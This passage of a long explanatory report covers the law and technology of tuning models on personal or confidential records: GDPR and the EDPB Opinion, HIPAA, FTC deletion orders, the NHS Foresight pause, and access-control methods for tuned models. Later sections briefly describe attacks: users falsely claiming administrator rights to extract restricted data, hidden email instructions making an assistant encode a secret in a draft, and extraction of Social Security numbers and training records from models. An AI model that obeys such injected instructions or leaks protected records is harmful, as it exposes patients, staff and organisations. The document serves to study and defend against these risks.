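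Putting data in the model's context works better than tuning for facts that change, records that only some people may see, and anything the organisation may have to delete. Most questions to a company database are like this. Tuning suits a stable, high-volume task with many finished examples and one group of users, or a machine too small to run a strong model. The hospital group has both kinds of work. It could tune a small model to propose codes for its letters, if its data rules allow training on them, and still retrieve the current coding manual for each letter so that changes to the manual take effect the same day.

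## When privacy law allows personal records to be used for training

Suppose the hospital group is in the EU and wants to tune that small coding model on its own letters. Its privacy officer has to check the plan against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. The officer records the results in a data protection impact assessment, which the law requires for large-scale use of health records. The GDPR does not forbid training as such, but the plan has to pass each of several separate tests.

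The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the EU's national privacy authorities, has issued the most detailed guidance. In September 2024 the Irish authority, which supervises many of the big technology companies, asked the board four questions about AI models. The board answered them that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Opinion explains how authorities should judge cases but does not decide any, and courts may disagree with it.

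### Whether the letters and the model are personal data

The discharge letters are personal data, since each one concerns a named patient. Replacing the names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, does not change this for the hospital group, because it still holds the records that link each code to a person. The position of an outside firm is less clear. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025, in a dispute between the EDPS and the EU's Single Resolution Board, that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. Discharge letters are unlikely to meet this condition, since a rare disease, an admission date and a small town can together identify a patient.

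The tuned model may be personal data too. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relations between pieces of text. The EDPB took a stricter view. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, so authorities have to look at each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely for every person in the training data:

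- somebody extracts that person's data from the model directly
- somebody obtains it, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model

The EDPB permits only an "insignificant" likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model, and it gives no number. The assessment has to cover all the means that the hospital group or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including outsiders who get the model without permission. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anyone can download. Output filters help against queries but not against someone who has the weights. Withstanding one known attack does not show that a model would withstand others.

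Researchers have extracted training text from language models, so the group cannot simply assert that its model is anonymous. It would need test results and records of how it prepared the data, and if these do not convince the authority, the authority may find that the group has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The group can instead treat the model as personal data, as it already treats the letters, and keep it behind the same access controls. Anonymity becomes important if the group wants to give the model to another hospital or publish the weights.

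### The legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is one, but the group would have to reach perhaps a hundred thousand former patients, and any of them could withdraw later. Companies that train models often rely on legitimate interest instead, and the Irish authority asked about this basis in particular. It is not open to public authorities for their official tasks, so a state-run hospital would probably need a national law that gives it a public task covering the work. For a private hospital, the EDPB describes three steps:

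1. **Interest.** The organisation must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at present. The board's examples include building a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud. Shortening the time that coders spend on a letter would very likely qualify.
2. **Necessity.** The training must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of serving it just as well. If a model that involves no personal data would do the job, training on personal data is not necessary.
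3. **Balance.** The patients' interests and rights must not outweigh the hospital's interest.

The coding model is most vulnerable at the second step. Cook and colleagues greatly improved a model's coding by tuning it only on artificial notes, and an authority could reasonably ask why the group does not do the same. The group could reply that Cook and colleagues also tested their model on artificial notes, so nobody knows how well it handles real letters. To settle this, the group could tune one model on artificial notes and another on real letters, then compare them on a small set of real letters that human coders have already coded. If the two score about the same, the case for using the patients' letters fails.

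At the third step, much depends on what patients could reasonably expect when the hospital collected their data. The EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. A direct relationship with patients helps, which the hospital has but a software company that buys the letters does not.

An organisation that seems likely to fail the balancing test can add safeguards. It could replace names in the training set with invented ones, let patients opt out without giving a reason, or wait between assembling the dataset and training on it so that people have time to object. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards. For example, Article 21 already gives people the right to object whenever an organisation relies on legitimate interest, and the organisation can refuse only if it has compelling grounds.

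### What the Opinion leaves out

The EDPB expressly leaves several matters out of the Opinion, including impact assessments and automated decisions. It also leaves out whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected and when anyone may train on health data, the two questions that matter most to a hospital.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists the factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the kind of data, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The first factor favours the coding model, because human coders already read the same letters to assign the same codes. Training a general medical assistant for sale would be much harder to connect with treating the patient. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible if suitable safeguards are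 in place, but how far a commercial product can count as research is debatable.

The EDPB does not analyse compatibility, but its remarks on how to describe a purpose are useful here. It tells authorities to expect some detail on what type of model an organisation is building, what it should do, and whether it is for internal use or for sale. "A model that proposes ICD codes to our own coders" meets that standard. "Developing AI to improve care" is too vague, and would give the privacy officer nothing definite to compare with the original purpose.

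Health data needs a further legal ground because Article 9 prohibits its use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that the prohibition covers an entire dataset collected in bulk if it contains a single sensitive item that the collector cannot separate out. This could also apply to an archive of office email, since some employees will have written about being ill.

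Three of the exceptions could apply to a hospital. The first is explicit consent, which has the practical problems already described. The second seems the best fit for coding. It covers the management of health care systems and services, under EU or national law and by staff who have a duty of secrecy. The third covers scientific research that has a basis in law. The second and third depend partly on national legislation, so a group with hospitals in two countries may find that the same model is allowed in one but not the other.

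### Using no more than necessary

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data that its purpose requires. Names, addresses and patient numbers are not needed to assign a diagnosis code, so the group should remove them before training, whatever its legal basis. The EDPB also asks authorities to consider the amount of data. The group could find out how many letters it needs by tuning on 10,000, then 30,000, then 100,000. If the score stops rising at 30,000, the group has no good reason to use the other 70,000 letters.

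### Erasure, and models built unlawfully

A patient who asks the hospital to erase a discharge letter will usually fail, because national laws require hospitals to keep medical records for years. Those laws don't require the hospital to keep the copy in the training set. The group should therefore record which letters went into which version of the model, delete the copy when it has to, and train the next version without it. If it trained only an adapter, starting again from the same base model takes fairly little compute. Under the EDPB's test, the current version still contains the patient's data if somebody could extract it by means reasonably likely to be used, and the group may then have to withdraw that version too.

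The stakes are higher if the group had no right to train on the letters in the first place. An authority can then impose a fine, suspend the use of the data, order the group to erase part or all of the dataset, or order it to erase the model. According to the EDPB, the measure has to be proportionate, and an authority may take into account that the organisation can put things right by retraining. What happens to later use of the model depends on who uses it and on what it still contains:

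| Situation | Position under the Opinion |
|---|---|
| The organisation that broke the law uses the model, which still contains personal data | Authorities decide case by case. The original breach can make the later use unlawful |
| Another organisation uses the model, which still contains personal data | The user must have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
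| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, though an authority can still act on the original breach |

The second row affects almost any hospital that downloads a base model, because developers disclose little about their training data. The EDPB accepts that how thorough the check must be can vary with the risk, so a hospital probably meets its duty by reading the published summary and looking for rulings against the developer.

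Even with the third row, it would be risky for a developer to plan on breaking the law first and anonymising afterwards, since the authority could still order measures against the original training, and national law can be stricter. The board cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), but the changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate.

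The Council's text adds an Article 88bis, under which organisations may process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen points out that many developers already rely on this basis, and that it requires weighing their interest against people's rights, so the weighing would remain. The privacy group noyb, which brings complaints against technology companies, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that companies' interests would typically prevail automatically. It adds that the safeguards in the text already apply, which is correct, since the right to object has been in the GDPR from the start. The article's reference to the existing legal basis favours Cornelißen's reading that the weighing would remain, but an article written specifically for AI would give companies a strong argument in any dispute.

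The hospital group would gain very little from it, because the Council allows only a narrow exception for health data, covering sensitive details that end up in training data incidentally. A developer that finds such details has to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A set of discharge letters is health data gathered on purpose, so the group would still need an exception under Article 9.

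A new Article 25a could matter more. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data itself. The EDPB and the EDPS objected, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the old definition. But under Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party who cannot identify anyone from it. Firms that process data on another organisation's behalf would always stay under the GDPR. A firm hired to tune the hospital's own model would therefore have every duty of a processor, while a firm that took the same coded letters for its own product might have no duties under the GDPR. The hospital would still need a legal ground for handing the letters over, and that requirement would be the main protection left to patients.

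Much of this could still change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though one of Germany's complaints was that no impact assessment had been done beforehand. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and to anonymise it. In October, Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), one of them, the conservative Aura Salla, wants real deregulation, and the other, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, refuses any compromise on data protection.

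### The American approach

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Separate laws cover banks, schools and children's data online, and many states have their own laws. Health records fall under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, whose Privacy Rule applies to hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle records for them. Under this rule, whether health records can be used for training depends mainly on who trains the model and for whose benefit.

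A hospital may use medical records without the patients' permission for treatment, for payment and for "health care operations", which include quality improvement and general administration. The Privacy Rule does not mention model training, but tuning a model to propose billing codes for the hospital's own letters falls well within payment and operations. The hospital must still use only the minimum information necessary for the task.

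If an outside firm does the tuning, the hospital needs a business associate agreement with it. This contract lists what the firm may do with the records, which in general is limited to what the hospital could do itself. The firm has to protect the records, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the records if that is feasible.

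Training the firm's own next product, by contrast, serves the firm's business rather than the hospital's operations. Business associates may use records for their own "proper management and administration", and a vendor might argue that this includes improving its product. That argument is a stretch, because the phrase seems to refer to tasks more like accounting. It is safer to remove the identifying details under HIPAA's standards, after which the Privacy Rule no longer applies, but the vendor may do this only if the agreement permits it.

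| Who trains, and what for | Does HIPAA require patients' permission? |
|---|---|
| A hospital, for its own billing codes | No |
| A vendor, tuning that model for the hospital | No, with a business associate agreement |
| A vendor, for a product it will sell to others | Generally yes, unless the records are de-identified |
| Hospital researchers, for a published study | Yes, unless a review board waives it or the data has few enough identifiers |

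If a hospital's agreement lets its vendor de-identify records, that clause can decide whether the hospital's letters end up in a commercial product. The clause on returning records was written with files in mind, so lawyers can argue about whether tuned weights that may contain patient data count as records. A hospital would do better to state in the contract who owns the weights and when the vendor must delete them.

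Patients have little power to enforce these rules because HIPAA gives them no right to sue. One patient sued Google and the University of Chicago under other laws over records the university had shared for research on predictive models. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because he could not show that the sharing had harmed him.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, oversees some of the companies that HIPAA does not cover. It acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and in several settlements it has required companies to delete models along with the data used to build them.

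In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but for most users it was on by default and could not be switched off. The company used some of their photos to develop technology that it offered to other businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the face recognition models and algorithms built with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its diet app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete face images and the algorithms developed from them, after its cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

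The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking its word, so it did not need to show that the models still contained anybody's photo. The EDPB instead considers what remains in the model and whether deletion is proportionate. The FTC's approach is easier to apply to a small model with a single purpose, and would be very hard to apply to a large general model in which the unlawful data was a tiny share of trillions of tokens. Because these cases ended in settlements, no court has ruled on whether the FTC could require deletion.

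For the hospital group, the threat applies mainly to vendors, because the FTC Act mostly covers for-profit companies and many American hospitals are non-profits. A vendor that promised a hospital not to train on its letters, and then trained on them anyway, would have deceived its customer much as Everalbum deceived its users.

### The pause of Foresight

In England, questions about governance halted the training of a model on the medical records of almost the whole population. Foresight, a research project by University College London and King's College London, trained a generative model to predict what happens next in a person's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model.

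NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a model trained on de-identified records of about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023, covering more than 10 billion events such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations. The data and the trained model stayed in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed research platform. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

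In early June 2025, NHS England paused the project after the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that family doctors did not know their patients' data, collected for Covid-19 research, was being used to train an AI model. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data while the facts were established and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. Family doctors are legally responsible for their patients' records, so the use of this data "beyond its scope", as the college's chair put it in the RCGP (2025) statement, concerned them directly.

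The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Commissioner in July that researchers had stretched a pandemic approval to cover something new. The public register of data uses had one line from 2020, which does not describe Foresight, and work on Foresight began only in 2023.

NHS England replied that strict controls kept the data secure and that protecting patients' privacy was central to the project. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that NHS England also cited a data sharing agreement and a review by a GP advisory group. NHS England presented Foresight as Covid research on the grounds that the model was meant to help predict health outcomes after the pandemic. But the same case study lists going beyond Covid-related research among the team's next aims, and a model trained on 40,000 types of medical event is plainly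 capable of that. Both sides may have described the paperwork accurately, if the advisers approved the wider Covid project without knowing that it would produce a generative model.

NHS England agreed to the pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. Its page about Foresight, last edited on 14 July 2025, still had a notice in July 2026 that the research was paused. The Commissioner's office corresponded with NHS England about the model. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the office withheld part of the letters when somebody requested them under freedom of information law. The dispute has therefore delayed the research by at least a year, and the public still does not know whether the training was lawful.

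### Do the rules block useful models?

Critics think the rules prevent too much useful work. Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the Council for backing away from simplification. The argument is stronger for medicine than for chatbots. NHS England says that population-wide data lets researchers study rare diseases and minority groups that smaller datasets often miss, and Foresight's researchers hoped to find chances for early treatment that might save lives (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*). Because the rules give no number for "insignificant" and national laws on health data differ, a cautious privacy officer may also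 turn down a plan that the law would allow. Nobody counts how many models go unbuilt for this reason.

Defenders reply that the rules make people look for better methods. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon argues that good regulation supports competitiveness because businesses and citizens invest in markets where protections are dependable. Under the necessity test, a hospital must ask whether artificial notes would do, and the EDPB tells authorities to give weight to techniques such as differential privacy. HIPAA gives vendors a commercial reason to remove identities, because it lets them train on de-identified records without asking each patient. Cook and colleagues trained on artificial notes and Dai and colleagues on anonymised letters, and both got useful coding models. These results support the defenders only modestly,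 since neither shows what real, unaltered letters would have added.

The critics' case looks weak for the hospital's own coding model. A lawful route probably exists in both the EU and the United States, though it requires some paperwork and a few comparison runs. A vendor that wants the letters for a general product faces a real obstacle, but the law is meant to treat that use differently because patients gave their details to a hospital, not a software company.

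Foresight is a problem for the defenders' argument, because the researchers had already adopted many of the safer methods. They worked on de-identified records in a closed environment and kept the model there too, but the project still stopped. The doctors objected to the purpose the data was used for, and no technique could have resolved that. Regulators who want researchers to invest in safer methods also need to tell them early whether the purpose is acceptable. For Foresight, that would have been in 2023, before training began.

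## Confidentiality duties and access rights in a tuned model

Once someone has removed the engineers' names, privacy law does not cover a record of why a machine broke down, because it contains no information about a living person. The record may still be among the most valuable things a factory owns, and other rules can forbid training on it.

In *Customer data for AI use*, the technology lawyer Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides, from which the vendor removes employee names, customer identifiers and serial numbers. A rival would gain a great deal from learning that a certain mix of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a failure, and little from learning that one machine stopped at 3:17 on a Tuesday afternoon. The failure pattern remains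 in the data because it never depended on a name. The categories into which the manufacturer sorts its failures also remain, and they reflect what its engineers have learned to look for.

If the vendor trains a product for the whole industry on these records, other factories may get the same early warnings without seeing a document. Brown calls this a knowledge leak. Contracts usually say that the customer owns its data and that the vendor must delete it when the contract ends. These clauses do not prevent the leak, because the vendor can delete the data and keep the weights. A clause that specifies which models the vendor may train, and who may use them, would do more to prevent it.

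The example is hypothetical, and a shared model might learn very little from one customer among thousands. The risk seems greatest when a vendor has a few customers in a narrow industry and tunes a small model on their records, which is also when the tuning would help most.

### Duties that do not depend on names

Know-how like this is usually protected as a trade secret. In American and EU law, information qualifies if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A manufacturer that let a vendor train a shared product on its methods could struggle to show that it had taken such steps. It would also have a weak claim against a rival that simply bought the product, since the rival took nothing improperly.

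Software firms that host other companies' records commonly promise in their contracts to use those records only to provide the service. If such a firm tunes one model on the records of 300 customers, each customer's records help to serve the other 299, which is hard to reconcile with the promise. Tuning a separate model for each customer on its own records fits the wording much better.

Lawyers owe a duty of confidence to companies as well as people. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs. A firm that acts for two competitors also has to stop each team from seeing the other's files, and a model tuned on both sets of files would undo that separation. Bankers have a similar duty, and in Switzerland a banker who breaks it can go to prison.

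Export controls apply to technical information with military or strategic uses, such as some aircraft and chip designs. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An aerospace company may therefore have to withhold a design file from one of its foreign engineers, and a cautious company would also withhold a model tuned on that file. Access to a classified document requires both a clearance and a need to know.

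In several of these cases, the organisation may lawfully hold the data and could tune a model on it without sending anything outside, but it would still have to deny some of its own staff access to the tuned model.

### Who may use a model tuned on restricted files

A file store checks each reader, but everyone who uses a tuned model works with the same weights. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, draw the strict conclusion that a person may use a tuned model only if that person may read every document in the tuning set. If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, then the people who may use a model tuned on documents d₁ to dₙ are

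R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

Adding a document can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, of whom 40 may read the personnel files, 12 may read the file on a planned merger, and 3 may read both:

| The company tunes the model on | People who may use it |
|---|---|
| Documents open to all staff | 4,000 |
| Open documents and personnel files | 40 |
| Open documents and the merger file | 12 |
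| All of these | 3 |

Of the 49 people allowed to read at least one of the restricted sets, 46 are not allowed to use the model tuned on everything.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that a model can disclose the content of a merger file in paraphrase, without having memorised its wording. An output filter can catch account numbers, but it cannot detect whether an answer came from documents that the user may not read. Differential privacy limits the influence of single records, but a secret like a merger appears in hundreds of related ones. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Oracle's Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) also hold that access control must work every time.

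The rule is convincing for a chatbot that accepts any question. It is probably too strict for the hospital group's coding model, because ordinary software can restrict that model's output to a fixed list of codes. If a coder may not read another hospital's psychiatric letters, they learn almost nothing about those letters from seeing a code proposed for the letter on their screen. If the model could also answer in free text, the group would have to apply the rule in full.

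### Choosing the documents and the users together

The simplest way to comply is to tune only on documents that all staff may read. The model can still learn how the company works, because house style, procedures and glossaries are usually open to everyone. Restricted files consist more of particular facts, which can stay in a retrieval system.

Bhatt and colleagues describe a more general method. If an administrator names the intended users, software scans the permission lists and keeps every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, the software looks for a group of people and a set of documents such that each person may read each document, which graph theorists call a biclique. The goal is to find the biclique with the most person-document pairs, as a compromise between many users and much data. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so the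 software starts from each distinct permission list, collects the documents open to everyone on it, adds anyone else who may read all of them, and keeps the biclique with the most pairs.

Counting pairs of people and documents favours models with large audiences. Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, 2,000 open documents and 500 personnel files. If people are counted individually, a model for all staff, tuned on the open documents, has 4,000 × 2,000 = 8 million pairs. A model for the 40 personnel staff, tuned on the open documents and the personnel files, has 40 × 2,500 = 100,000. The software would choose the all-staff model, which contains nothing from the personnel files. The method can also count a whole group as one entry, which changes the totals. A personnel department that wants its own model has to name the model's users.

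Microsoft built a version of this into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies tune models on their own files, and which only its early-access customers could use in early 2026. Microsoft says a company's existing security groups determine who can use a tuned model. But the product tunes on a snapshot of the files. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by PUPUWEB, the snapshot does not update when the files change, and data loss prevention rules on the original files do not apply to it. If an administrator later closes one of those files to half the group, the model still reflects the file's contents. To keep to the rule, somebody would have to remove those people's access to the model or retrain it without the file.

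### One model or adapter for each group

Training a separate model for each group also satisfies the rule, but each model then learns from less data. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) measured the resulting loss of quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. They had no access-controlled data, so they used film reviews and recipes, treating each of 50 films and 10 kinds of dish as a separate access level.

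The secrecy test measured how well an attacker could tell a restricted detail, such as an actor's name, from a plausible substitute. A score of 0.5 means the attacker did no better than guessing, and 1 means it told them apart perfectly.

| Approach | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model tuned on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
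| One model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA is a compromise that splits the access levels into two halves and trains one model on each. For the users of a given level, it also tunes the model from the other half on that level's documents. When the two models generate text together, DOMBA gives each possible next token roughly the lower of their two ratings. If only the model trained on the merger file rates the merger's code name as likely, the other model's low rating keeps the name out of the answer.

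This works only if no secret appears in both halves, so a company would have to put the finance and legal files on the merger in the same half. The attack scores are still above 0.5, which fails the strict rule. The disadvantage of separate models may be smaller today. Segal and colleagues used a 2018 model with 117 million weights and as few as 160 reviews per film, whereas a current model already writes fluently before any tuning.

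Adapters make separate models cheaper, because the groups can share one base model. Jayaraman and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public datasets, each divided into between 3 and 10 "security domains". Software outside the model checks who the user is and loads only the permitted adapter. If it loads the right one, an answer cannot draw on another domain's training records. The researchers checked this with a membership inference test, a way of inferring from a model's behaviour which records it was trained on. On four of the five datasets, the test identified the active domain almost perfectly, with scores of 0.93 or more.

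Users with access to several domains are harder to handle. Switching on several adapters at once made them interfere with each other, and performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merging the adapters into one worked better for larger numbers of domains, but quality still fell as more were added. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama's accuracy fell by 0.59 when it used an adapter trained for the wrong combination instead of the right one. The same swap lowered accuracy by only 0.20 with two adapters switched on together and 0.18 with merged adapters, presumably because even the right adapters no longer worked well when used in these ways.

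The number of combined adapters grows quickly, and ten domains allow up to 1,023 combinations. The company in the example would need only three adapters, one for the 37 people with personnel access alone, one for the 9 with merger access alone and one for the 3 with both. If someone leaves the merger team, an administrator can withdraw that person's adapter without retraining anything. Real permissions are often messier. For example, managers may be allowed to read only their own team's files. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle deep, overlapping hierarchies.

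### Training one model to respect permissions

Other researchers try to tune a single model so that its answers depend on who is asking. In Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues' *sudoLLM*, software adds a subtle signal about the user to each query, and the model is trained to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorised user. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model on explicit permission labels and has it refuse when they do not match. *Contextual Candour* (2026) gives a person with partial access a general answer instead of a refusal. It reports substantially less leakage, but the tests used synthetic and adapted data, and language models judged the results.

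*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed failure rates, using questions about a simulated medical system whose users have four levels of permission. The restricted details were in the model's context, so the results measure how well a model withholds information it has been given there, and are only weak evidence about secrets in its weights. The researchers compared the model's internal activity with and without a statement of the user's permissions and found that the differences lay along a few directions. They then trained a small correction along those directions for each permission level, without changing the model's own weights.

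| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 0.85 | 96.8% | 0.77 | 97.0% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 0.83 | 9.0% | 0.54 | 42.2% |
| ControlNet, an earlier correction method | 0.62 | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% |
| PERMIT | 0.83 | 0.0% | 0.80 | 2.5% |

PERMIT did far better than written rules, but its leak rate did not stay at zero when users falsely claimed to be administrators. In those tests, Llama leaked 1.0% of the time with PERMIT and 14.0% with written rules. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an employee who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper offers no formal guarantee and recommends using the method in addition to ordinary access control.

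Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried to switch off knowledge inside the weights. They adapted Qwen3-1.7B so that software could reduce the capacity of 84 of its internal components separately for each user, and searched for settings that suppressed hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On questions kept out of the search, the suppression fell by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed, so the restricted model did no worse than the unrestricted one. Combining several settings for one user could also damage the model's general ability, even when each did little harm alone. The study tested public knowledge in a small model, so it is only indirect evidence about company files. It suggests that a model can look well controlled on the questions used to set its controls and fail on others.

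All of these methods leave the restricted knowledge in the weights. Vanagas and colleagues claim protection only against people who query the model, because further training can undo the restrictions. A company could reasonably use such a model to keep draft policies from circulating early, but a single leak from the merger file may be enough to move a share price.

### Leaving restricted files to retrieval

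The company can instead tune on open documents and retrieve restricted ones for each question, as long as the search service checks permissions before any text reaches the model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's harmless answers carry some information about a secret in its context, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. An attacking program, trained by trial and error, used this to extract complete Social Security numbers from realistic agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

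Bhatt and colleagues would also check what the people who receive the answer may read. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, hidden instructions in Bob's email could make the assistant encode a secret in the draft's wording, and Alice might approve the reply without noticing. Under their proposal, the assistant would use only documents that both Alice and Bob may read.

Retrieval is enough for most restricted files. An adapter is worth training for a stable group with a lot of its own material, such as a personnel department, provided that every member is allowed to read all of it.

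### Classified networks

American defence rules of the 1980s called a computer system "dedicated" if every user had the clearance and the need to know for everything on it. On a "system high" network, every user had the clearance, but file permissions still had to limit each user to what they needed to know. A tuned model has no file permissions, so it is suitable only for a dedicated system. A model tuned on secret reports has to stay on a secret network, and even there, only people who need to know what is in all of those reports should have access to it.

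In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, language models on classified networks had only processed such data at run time, for example to analyse targets in Iran. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data centre and that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* and beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* cover the same plan.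 All three articles repeat the MIT Technology Review report, which cites an unnamed defence official, so they count as one source.

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on these networks (Bloomberg Government (2026), *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*). Deals with Nvidia, Google and SpaceX followed on 1 May (Setty (2026), *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. The tuning data may or may not have been classified, since the label would also fit a model tuned on unclassified manuals.

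The Decoder's account covers who would own the data but not who would own the tuned weights. A company would presumably want its engineers to inspect a copy that behaved badly. The rule for tuned models would let them do so only inside the accredited centre, and only if they were cleared for all the data the copy had been trained on.

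## What a tuned model can reveal about its training records

A strict rule on who may use a tuned model makes sense only if the model can reveal the records it was tuned on. Regulators treat this as possible. The EDPB wants evidence before it accepts that a model is anonymous, and HIPAA prohibits unauthorised disclosure of patient information, which presumably includes disclosure through a model's answers. Security teams also worry about theft, because anyone who copies the weights can query the model without limits, logs or filters. The healthcare review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* follows Google's Secure AI Framework and lists extraction of training data as a risk of the model itself, separate from the risks to stored data.

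How much a given model leaks has to be measured. In results from 2025 and 2026, leakage ranged from almost nothing to whole passages of patients' notes.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised part of a training record if it can reproduce the text from its weights. Extraction means getting the model to do so. Someone who knows how a patient's discharge letter begins might enter those lines and receive the diagnosis that followed. Researchers extracted training text from GPT-2, an early language model, in 2021.

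Membership inference shows only whether a given record was in the training data. That reveals little to someone who already holds the whole letter, unless the records were chosen for a sensitive reason. Suppose the hospital group tuned a model on all the letters about its patients with HIV. Someone who held one of those letters, about a broken wrist, could learn that the patient has HIV by finding that the letter was in the training data. Membership inference also helps with extraction, because it can separate real records from text that the model made up.

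### Planted codes and the exposure measure

An organisation can test for memorisation by adding invented records with secret codes to its training data. Researchers call these records canaries. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a way to score such tests, called exposure, and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email. The tester has the tuned model rate every possible code as a continuation of the planted record, sorts the codes from most to least probable, and finds the rank of the real one:

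exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

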